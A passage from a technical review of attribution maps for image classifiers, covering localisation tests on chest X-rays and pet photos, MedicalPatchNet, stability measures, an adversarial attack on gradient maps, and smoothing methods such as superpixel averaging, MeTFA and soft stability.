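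Their first measure, Relevance Rank Accuracy, takes as many top-scored pixels as the outline contains and calculates the share that fall inside it. A random ranking would score about the share of the image that the outline covers. The table gives the average over the eleven classifiers, calculated from their published results, and its last row gives this chance level. GradientSHAP is a variant of integrated gradients that averages over several baselines and adds noise.

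| Method | COVID | Pets | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch shuffling | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.015 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.016 |
| Plain gradient | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.023 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.026 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.024 |
| Random ranking (approximate) | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.014 |

Patch shuffling ranked first on the COVID X-rays and last on the other two data sets, where it was barely better than chance. This may be because chest X-rays are roughly aligned with each other and pet photographs are not. Patch size may also matter for pneumothorax. The average outline covers 709 pixels, less than three patches of 16 by 16, so a small error in position can mean missing it completely. No method did well, and grouping pixels into patches had no consistent benefit on these data.

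The second measure, Dual-Polarity Precision, averages the share of positive scores inside the outline and the share of negative scores outside it. A random map with both signs gets about 0.5. The three signed gradient methods stayed between 0.495 and 0.504 on every data set, so by this measure they were hardly distinguishable from noise. Patch shuffling reached 0.61 on the COVID X-rays but stayed close to 0.5 or fell below it on the other two data sets.

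Grad-CAM's maps have no negative scores, so the second share is zero and the measure cannot exceed 0.5. On the pet photographs, a random map with only positive scores would get half the outline's share of the image area, or about 0.15. Grad-CAM gets 0.155 to 0.225, which Cedro and Chlebus call clearly higher than the baseline, but they set that baseline at 0. Grad-CAM's advantage is therefore much smaller than they suggest, and its values are not comparable with those of methods that also give negative scores.

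Larger models did not reliably produce maps that matched the outlines better. Of 90 comparisons between models from the same family, 48 showed no significant difference. The largest model came first in 11, and a smaller one matched or beat it in the other 31. Most differences were small, even when statistically significant. Pretraining also had mixed effects. Of 60 comparisons, the pretrained model did better in 15, the model trained from scratch did as well or better in 15, and the other 30 showed no significant difference. The clearest gain was for Grad-CAM on the pet photographs, where ImageNet pretraining raised ResNet-50's rank accuracy from 0.37 to 0.46.

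### MedicalPatchNet

Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2025), in *MedicalPatchNet*, change the classifier so that its output comes directly from separate patches. The system processes a chest X-ray in four steps:

1. Divide the 512 by 512 image into 64 patches of 64 by 64 pixels.
2. Run the same network, EfficientNetV2-S, on each patch separately, to get a logit for each of 14 findings.
3. Average the 64 logits for each finding.
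4. Convert each average into a probability.

Unlike Sum-of-Parts, MedicalPatchNet uses a fixed grid and weights every patch equally. Each patch contributes its logit divided by 64, and these contributions add up exactly to the final logit. A contribution is not the same as a removal score, because blacking out a patch replaces its logit with the network's logit for a black patch, which need not be zero.

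Wienholt and colleagues trained MedicalPatchNet on 223,414 X-rays with whole-image labels and no outlines. They compared it with the same network applied to whole images, using AUROC, which measures how reliably positive cases rank above negative ones. Averaged over the ten findings for which they had outlines, MedicalPatchNet scored 0.907 and the whole-image network 0.908. Over all 14 findings, the scores were 0.902 and 0.911, with a noticeable loss for pneumonia. Splitting the image lowers the score only slightly when the evidence is local, but MedicalPatchNet cannot combine signs from distant patches. The gap was slightly larger on everyday photographs with several objects.

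The localisation test used 668 X-rays with outlines drawn by radiologists. The hit rate is the share of cases in which the map's highest point lies inside the outline. Overlap, which was also measured, is the area that the thresholded map and the outline share, divided by the area they cover together. "Scaled" maps are the patch logits multiplied by the predicted probability of the finding.

| Map | Hit rate | Overlap, all cases | Overlap, correct detections only |
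|---|---|---|---|
| MedicalPatchNet, raw | 0.485 | 0.056 | 0.164 |
| MedicalPatchNet, scaled | 0.471 | 0.069 | 0.168 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.376 | 0.052 | 0.227 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.325 | 0.054 | 0.238 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.303 | 0.049 | 0.215 |

A radiologist had a hit rate of 0.814. The "all cases" column includes false alarms and missed findings, both of which count as zero overlap. MedicalPatchNet scores highest in that column, but all three gradient or activation maps overlap the outlines better when the finding is present and the map marks a region.

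The hit rates behind the average also differ widely between findings. Wienholt and colleagues say that MedicalPatchNet was best for nine of the ten findings, but they count whichever of its two maps did better on each. The raw map alone scored lower than Grad-CAM on six findings, including an enlarged heart (0.269 against 0.376). Its average is higher mainly because of pneumothorax (0.794 against 0.195), lung lesions (0.564 against 0.216) and medical devices (0.668 against 0.272), and the confidence intervals for pneumothorax and lung lesions are very wide. The scaled map scored higher than Grad-CAM on nine findings, so its results are more consistent evidence of better localisation.

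The maps also explain different classifiers. Grad-CAM and the other two methods explain the ordinary EfficientNetV2-S, which takes the whole image as input. If MedicalPatchNet relies more on the lesions, its maps would match the outlines better even if Grad-CAM described EfficientNetV2-S perfectly. Running Grad-CAM on MedicalPatchNet would help separate the effect of the classifier from that of the explanation method, but the comparison does not include this.

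### Why a faithful map can miss the outline

Wienholt and colleagues do not treat a high hit rate as proof of faithfulness. They imagine a data set in which every X-ray with a fracture has an "R" printed on it and every other X-ray has an "L". A network learns to read the letter and ignores the bones. One attribution method marks the letter, and another marks a random spot on a bone. If the fracture covers 5% of the bone, the second method hits the fracture about 5% of the time and the first never does. The second method therefore scores higher on the localisation test, although only the first marks what the network uses.

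Similarly, the networks wrongly reported a pneumothorax on a real X-ray, and all four maps that Wienholt and colleagues show highlighted a chest tube, which doctors insert to drain air from around the lung. The tube often appears with a pneumothorax, so a network can learn to use it as a shortcut. Marking the tube was useful because it revealed the likely cause of the mistake, but a test based on outlines of the disease would not count it as correct.

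Importance scores can match radiologists' outlines poorly even when the network uses the right organ. For an enlarged heart, radiologists outline the whole heart, but a network may need only its edges to estimate the width.

Low agreement is therefore hard to interpret. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the near-zero scores on the pneumothorax X-rays may come from networks that use cues outside the outlined areas. But the maps could also be wrong, or too coarse for such small areas, and localisation scores alone can't distinguish these explanations. They are easier to distinguish with MedicalPatchNet, because its patch logits are part of the calculation that produces the prediction. If the patches over a chest tube have high logits for pneumothorax, they raised the pneumothorax score, even if a radiologist would not have marked them.

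## Stability under noise, retraining and resampling

Two X-rays of the same patient taken a minute apart differ slightly, and so do two networks trained on the same data. If the importance map changes completely between the two X-rays or the two networks, a doctor can learn little from a single map. Researchers test four kinds of change, and a method can be stable under one but not another.

| What changes | What stays the same | A typical measure |
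|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the picture | The network | Standard deviation of each score over noisy copies |
| A small change designed to alter the map | The network and the predicted class | Top-k overlap, rank correlation or maximum sensitivity |
| The training run | The picture | Similarity of the maps from two networks |
| The random draws inside the method | The picture and the network | Rank correlation between repeated runs |

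For data-set-level scores such as permutation importance, the choice of pictures is a further source of change.

Integrated gradients involves no random sampling, so it gives the same map every time for the same picture and network. LIME samples at random, so its maps can differ between runs. *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) shows two LIME runs on one photograph that highlight different regions.

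### Measuring the change

Top-k overlap is the fraction of the k highest-scored features that two maps share. Rank correlation compares the full rankings and runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Maximum sensitivity is the most a picture's map can change when the picture changes by up to a given amount. Programs usually estimate it by trying random changes, so they may miss the worst one and underestimate the sensitivity.

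In the four-pixel model f = 2·x1·x2 + max(x3, x4), raising x4 from 0.9 to 1.1 changes the single-pixel drops from 2, 2, 0.1 and 0 to 2, 2, 0 and 0.1. The top-2 overlap is 100%, but the top-3 overlap is 67% and the rank correlation is 0.78. The Euclidean distance between the two lists is only 0.14 because the pixels that swapped ranks had small scores.

Top-k overlap also depends on the fraction of features included in the top k. Two random maps share about 2% of their top 1,000 pixels in an image of 50,176 pixels, but about 25% of their top 49 patches out of 196. An overlap of 30% is therefore far above chance for the pixels but close to chance for the patches. Maximum sensitivity depends on the scale of the scores, so doubling every score doubles it.

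### Stable maps that explain nothing

A map that never changes, like those from the earlier example of a method that gives every group 0.5, is perfectly stable but useless, because a map has to change when the network starts to use different evidence.

One check is to replace the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and measure how quickly the map stops resembling the original. Lin and colleagues ran it on a small network that predicts wine quality from 11 chemical measurements. Maps from removal methods stopped resembling the originals sooner than those from integrated gradients and gradient times input, which is the desired result. Gan and colleagues cite earlier work in which many methods kept highlighting image edges as the network became random.

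The segments in a superpixel map come from the picture's colours, so randomizing the network's weights does not change their outlines. Maps made before and after randomization can therefore look similar even when their segment scores differ. Comparing the scores avoids this problem.

Whether a map should stay the same after retraining depends on its purpose. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* that differences between networks matter less to someone debugging one network, whose map should reflect that network's behaviour. They matter more to a scientist who uses the maps to learn about the world, for example to find signs of anaemia in retinal photographs. If two equally accurate networks give different maps, the scientist can't tell which features are signs of the disease and which result from one training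 run.

### An attack on gradient maps

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for changes to a picture that people cannot see and that leave the predicted class alone but alter the map as much as possible. Their attack works as follows:

1. Choose a goal: lower the scores of the top k pixels, move the map's centre of mass as far as possible, or raise the share of the total score that falls in a chosen region.
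2. Change every colour value by a small step in the direction that helps most, without letting any value move more than ε from the original.
3. Repeat step 2 up to 300 times, and keep the most successful picture that still has the original predicted class.

Like H-Sets, the attack needs second derivatives, so Ghorbani and colleagues computed its steps on a smooth approximation of the ReLU network. The resulting images also worked against the original network.

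"Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" reports attacks on plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, using CIFAR-10 and 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. All three methods proved vulnerable. In the published examples, the high scores move from the object to areas that a person would consider irrelevant, although the pictures look the same and the predicted class does not change.

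The four-pixel model shows why gradients are easy to attack. When x4 rises from 0.99 to 1.01, the gradient jumps from (2, 2, 1, 0) to (2, 2, 0, 1), a distance of 1.41. Any smaller change that takes x4 past x3 causes the same jump. The single-pixel drops change by only 0.014, because each drop is a difference between two outputs and the output changes continuously.

The sum of the gradient over group B is 1 on both sides of the jump, so grouping helps here. But it is not a general defence, because an attacker who raises a chosen region's share of the score changes the group score directly. Adding up the pixel scores in that region would only reproduce the false result.

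The attack also doesn't prove that the maps are wrong. In the four-pixel model, the output depends on pixel 4 instead of pixel 3 once pixel 4 becomes the larger of the two, and the gradient is correct in both cases. A network may also reach the same class from different evidence after the attack. The results show that a gradient map can describe one picture correctly and still mislead about a nearly identical one.

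### Bounds for removal-based scores

For scores based on removal, Lin and colleagues prove a limit on how much the map can change when the picture changes by a given distance. They assume that the classifier's output never changes by more than L times the distance between two pictures. The constant L, called the Lipschitz constant, measures the classifier's greatest sensitivity.

With a fixed baseline, hiding some features cannot increase the distance between the two pictures, so the output on each masked picture also changes by at most L·D. An occlusion score, a Shapley value or an equally weighted LIME score is an average of outputs with the feature visible minus an average of outputs with it hidden. Each average can move by L·D, so the score can move by 2·L·D. For a list of d scores, this gives

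distance between the two lists ≤ 2·√d·L·D

With groups, the number of groups g replaces d, so the limit falls from 448·L·D for 50,176 single pixels to 28·L·D for 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Lin and colleagues add that L itself may be smaller for groups, because the classifier has to handle fewer kinds of masked image.

The sixteenfold improvement overstates the gain in stability, because most of it comes from having fewer scores. The limit for each score is still 2·L·D, and copying each patch's score to all 256 of its pixels brings the limit for the whole map back to 448·L·D. Patches help because removing one usually changes the output more than removing a pixel does, so the same limit is smaller relative to the score.

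The limits are also much looser than the changes Lin and colleagues measured, because L describes the worst case over all inputs. In their image experiments, they scored 4-by-4-pixel patches on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 16-by-16-pixel patches on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, then added random noise. Training with stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to reduce L, made the scores more stable, but too much weight decay lowered the ImageNet network's accuracy.

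A similar limit applies when the network changes. The scores can move by at most 2·√d times the largest difference between the two networks' outputs. With a fixed baseline, that difference includes outputs on unrealistic masked pictures. Lin and colleagues illustrate the problem with two models that weight their four inputs (5, 0, 3, 1) and (0, 5, 3, 1). The first two features are always identical in the data, so the models agree on every real example. Their Shapley values still differ greatly with a fixed baseline, but are nearly the same when plausible values replace the missing features.

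Grouping the two identical features would also solve this problem. The models would then receive both features or neither, and with a baseline of zero their outputs would always agree. Unlike grouping, filling gaps with plausible values has the drawback that the filled values can change when the visible part of the picture changes. This adds a term to the limit for image noise, and the term can be very large when features are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels are.

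### Averaging gradients over superpixels

Gong and colleagues trace the instability of gradient maps across training runs mainly to the large number of pixels. Training can end in many different solutions, and with so many separate slopes, each run leaves its own pattern of noise. Their remedy does group pixels. It computes the gradient as usual, divides the picture into superpixels and gives every pixel in a segment S the segment's average:

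score = (1/|S|) · Σ ∂f/∂xi, summed over the pixels i in S

Here |S| is the number of pixels in the segment. The extra step needs no further runs of the network and also works with integrated gradients and other gradient methods.

In the four-pixel model, averaging turns both (2, 2, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 0, 1) into (2, 2, 0.5, 0.5), so the jump disappears. Gong and colleagues prove that averaging never increases the distance between two such maps. The squared distance falls by the number of pixels in each segment times the variance of the pixel differences inside it, summed over all segments. For group B, the differences are 1 and −1 and their variance is 1, so the squared distance falls by 2, from 2 to 0.

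The size of the gain depends on how similar the noise is at neighbouring pixels. If each pixel's noise has variance σ² and any two pixels in a segment of k pixels have noise with correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

σ² · (1 + (k − 1)·ρ) / k

With 50 pixels, the standard deviation falls to 14% of its original value if the noise is independent, but only to 46% if the noise has a correlation of 0.2 between pixels.

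The proof holds for any division of the image into groups, including random groups or one group that covers the whole image. It compares the averaged map of a trained network with the averaged map of an ideal network trained on unlimited data, so it doesn't show that averaging brings a map closer to the ideal pixel map. A single group with one score would be the most stable, but it would have no spatial detail.

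To measure stability, Gong and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on separate parts of CIFAR-10 and downloaded two versions of EfficientNet-B0 trained on ImageNet. For each architecture, they compared the two networks' attribution maps of each image using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity. Averaging the maps over superpixels raised their similarity considerably for almost every gradient method, to a level above that of LIME, XRAI and Score-CAM.

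Part of this increase may come from SSIM itself, which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows. Both networks' maps have the same segments because they are computed for the same picture, and each map is flat within a segment. Where both maps are flat, their contrast and pattern match even if their scores are unrelated. Maps with random scores on the same segments would have been a useful control.

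The faithfulness tests used 200 ImageNet photographs. The table gives deletion scores (lower is better) and insertion scores (higher is better) as percentages. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image, and its sparsified version also removes small values.

| Method | Deletion: pixels | Superpixels | Squares | Insertion: pixels | Superpixels | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
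| Plain gradient | 14.0 | 13.8 | 21.4 | 54.2 | 62.9 | 58.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.3 | 13.4 | 18.5 | 60.5 | 64.4 | 61.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 11.1 | 11.1 | 20.9 | 60.3 | 63.7 | 60.9 |
| Sparsified SmoothGrad | 14.9 | 13.7 | 19.3 | 61.9 | 61.6 | 60.7 |

Superpixels lost little on deletion and usually gained on insertion, although the insertion test favours coarse maps. Faithfulness correlation changed by at most about one percentage point. Squares did clearly worse than superpixels on deletion, and random groups lowered the insertion score by 11 to 16 points compared with single pixels. A group's average score is therefore informative only if its pixels play similar roles.

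Segment size also affects stability. For ImageNet, Gong and colleagues recommend 1,000 to 2,000 segments, or about 25 to 50 pixels per segment in a 224 by 224 image. Small segments made the maps much more stable with little loss of faithfulness, but very large ones reduced both stability and faithfulness. A large segment is more likely to mix positive and negative slopes, which cancel in the average.

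### MeTFA: a statistical test over noisy copies

Another way to reduce noise in attribution scores is to compute them for several noisy copies of the image. MeTFA (Median Test for Feature Attribution), by Gan and colleagues, does this with any attribution method and tests whether each pixel's score is reliably high or low. It uses the median because a few extreme scores can distort an average.

For the first version of the test, MeTFA sets a threshold by splitting the scores into a high cluster and a low one. It then counts how many copies give the pixel a score above the threshold. If the pixel's true median lay exactly at the threshold, each copy would have an even chance of giving a higher score. With ten copies, the chance of nine or more high scores would be 11/1,024, or about 1%, while the chance of eight or more would be 5.5%. At the usual 5% level, a pixel therefore needs at least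 nine high scores to count as important. It counts as unimportant if at least nine are low, and otherwise remains undecided.

The second version sorts the ten scores, finds a range that should contain the median with at least 95% confidence, and averages the scores in that range to make a smoother map. The published formula averages the second-lowest through eighth-lowest scores. Because this drops the lowest score and the two highest, the result is slightly too low if the noise is symmetrical.

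Gan and colleagues tested the smoothed maps on 100 ImageNet photographs with DenseNet-169 and RISE. They used uniform noise, normal noise and changes in brightness. Smoothing lowered the standard deviation of the scores, which lie between 0 and 1, from an average of 0.116 to between 0.050 and 0.052. Smoothing with one kind of noise also helped against the others. LIME and the plain gradient became more stable too, but Score-CAM improved only slightly.

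MeTFA used ten times as many maps in this comparison. For RISE at 1,000 masks per map, that means 10,000 forward passes instead of 1,000. If RISE draws new masks for every map, using 10,000 masks on the original picture would also have reduced some of the variation. Comparing MeTFA with that 10,000-mask map would show how much of the improvement comes from testing noisy copies and how much from the extra computation.

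"Significantly important" means that a method consistently gives the pixel a high score, so a pixel can pass the test even if the method is consistently wrong about it. The test also treats each pixel separately. If every median lay at the threshold, about 540 of 50,176 pixels would pass by chance, compared with about two of 196 patches.

### Soft stability: adding patches to an explanation

Jin and colleagues instead test whether the predicted class stays the same when more of the image is revealed. They treat the highest-scored patches as the explanation, hide the rest of the image, and record the predicted class before and after revealing a few more patches. In one of their examples, a network correctly predicts "loggerhead turtle" from LIME's patches alone, but revealing three more changes the prediction to "coral reef".

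An explanation is hard-stable with radius r if no choice of up to r extra patches changes the prediction. Soft stability replaces this yes-or-no condition with the stability rate:

τ(r) = share of all choices of up to r extra patches that leave the prediction unchanged

Suppose an explanation leaves four patches hidden, and one of them shows coral that always changes the prediction when added. For r = 1 there are five choices, counting adding nothing, and one includes the coral, so the stability rate is 4/5, or 0.8. For r = 2 there are 11 choices, four of which include the coral, so the rate is 7/11, or about 0.64. Hard stability fails at r = 1 in this example and would also fail if every patch changed the prediction, but the stability rate distinguishes the two cases.

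Checking every choice of patches to reveal soon becomes impossible. Jin and colleagues divide each picture into 196 patches and keep the top 49, which leaves 147 hidden. There are 10,879 ways to reveal up to two of the hidden patches and about 19 million ways to reveal up to four. Their method therefore draws N choices uniformly at random and estimates τ(r) as the share that preserve the prediction.

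A standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, shows how many draws are enough. The estimate lies within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ if

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = δ = 0.1 this gives 150 draws, the number used in the experiments. This number doesn't depend on the number of patches, r or the type of network. But keeping the error to at most 0.01 takes about 15,000 draws.

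Jin and colleagues also use the samples to certify hard stability. This requires at least ln δ / ln(1 − ε) draws, all of which must preserve the prediction. For ε = δ = 0.1, 22 such draws give 90% confidence that at most a tenth of all choices would change the prediction. This guarantee is weaker than the original definition of hard stability, since the sample could easily miss a few choices among millions that change the prediction.

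The older certificates, from a method called MuS, have no such gap. MuS replaces the classifier with a smoothed version that averages its outputs over randomly masked pictures, keeping each patch with probability λ. The explanation is then hard-stable up to

r = (p1 − p2) / (2λ)

where p1 and p2 are the smoothed classifier's two highest class probabilities on the explanation. With λ = 0.25, p1 = 0.7 and p2 = 0.2, the guarantee covers one extra patch. Even a completely confident classifier would get only two. A smaller λ extends the range but hides more of each picture, which lowers accuracy, and the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier instead of the original.

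The image tests used 2,000 ImageNet photographs, a vision transformer and two ResNets. For LIME's explanations, sampling gave useful guarantees at radii far larger than those the MuS certificates covered. LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates, followed by integrated gradients and MFABA, another gradient method. All four did better than randomly chosen patches. The MuS certificates hardly differed between methods.

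All the methods scored the same 196 patches, so the result is evidence that removal is more stable than gradients at the same level of detail. It does not show whether patch scores are more stable than pixel scores. Jin and colleagues tested only square patches and the top 25%, and they note that the results depend on the cut-off and the masking method.

The stability rate also compares each prediction with the one for the explanation alone, not the one for the full picture. If the 49 patches make the network predict "coral reef" and it keeps doing so as more patches appear, the explanation of the turtle picture gets a high rate. A useful test must therefore first check that the explanation preserves the original class. If it does, a high rate supports the assumption behind Alkhatib and Lowry's conformal method that a sufficient region stays sufficient as more of the picture is restored.

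Jin and colleagues found that light smoothing, with λ of at least 0.5, raised the stability rate, especially for the ResNets, and kept accuracy close to the original. Their theory accounts for part of the increase. If the unsmoothed classifier has a guaranteed stability rate of 0.8, smoothing with λ = 0.5 raises the guarantee to 0.9. But the attribution then applies to the smoothed classifier, which requires many forward passes for each prediction.

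### When the segment borders move

Averaging over a region reduces noise only if the region stays the same. Superpixel algorithms respond to colour, so noise that barely affects the classifier can move a region's border. Suppose the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4} in the four-pixel model become {1} and {2, 3, 4}. Removing the group that contains pixel 3 now lowers the output by 3 instead of 1, even though the classifier is the same and its output on the picture has hardly changed.

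Lin and colleagues assume the same groups for both pictures, so their limits do not cover this case. Gong and colleagues test retraining by comparing two networks' explanations of the same picture, and leave noise in the picture to future work. The evidence that superpixels make gradient maps more stable across training runs is therefore of little use for judging stability between two X-rays of the same patient.

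Segmenting the original picture once and using those segments for all its noisy copies keeps the segment borders the same in every copy. This works for SmoothGrad and MeTFA, which create the copies themselves, but two separate photographs would first need to be aligned. The borders of a fixed grid do not depend on colour, but a small camera shift can still move an object from one cell into the next. Using several segmentations, as XRAI does, makes the result less dependent on any single border but requires a rule for combining their scores.
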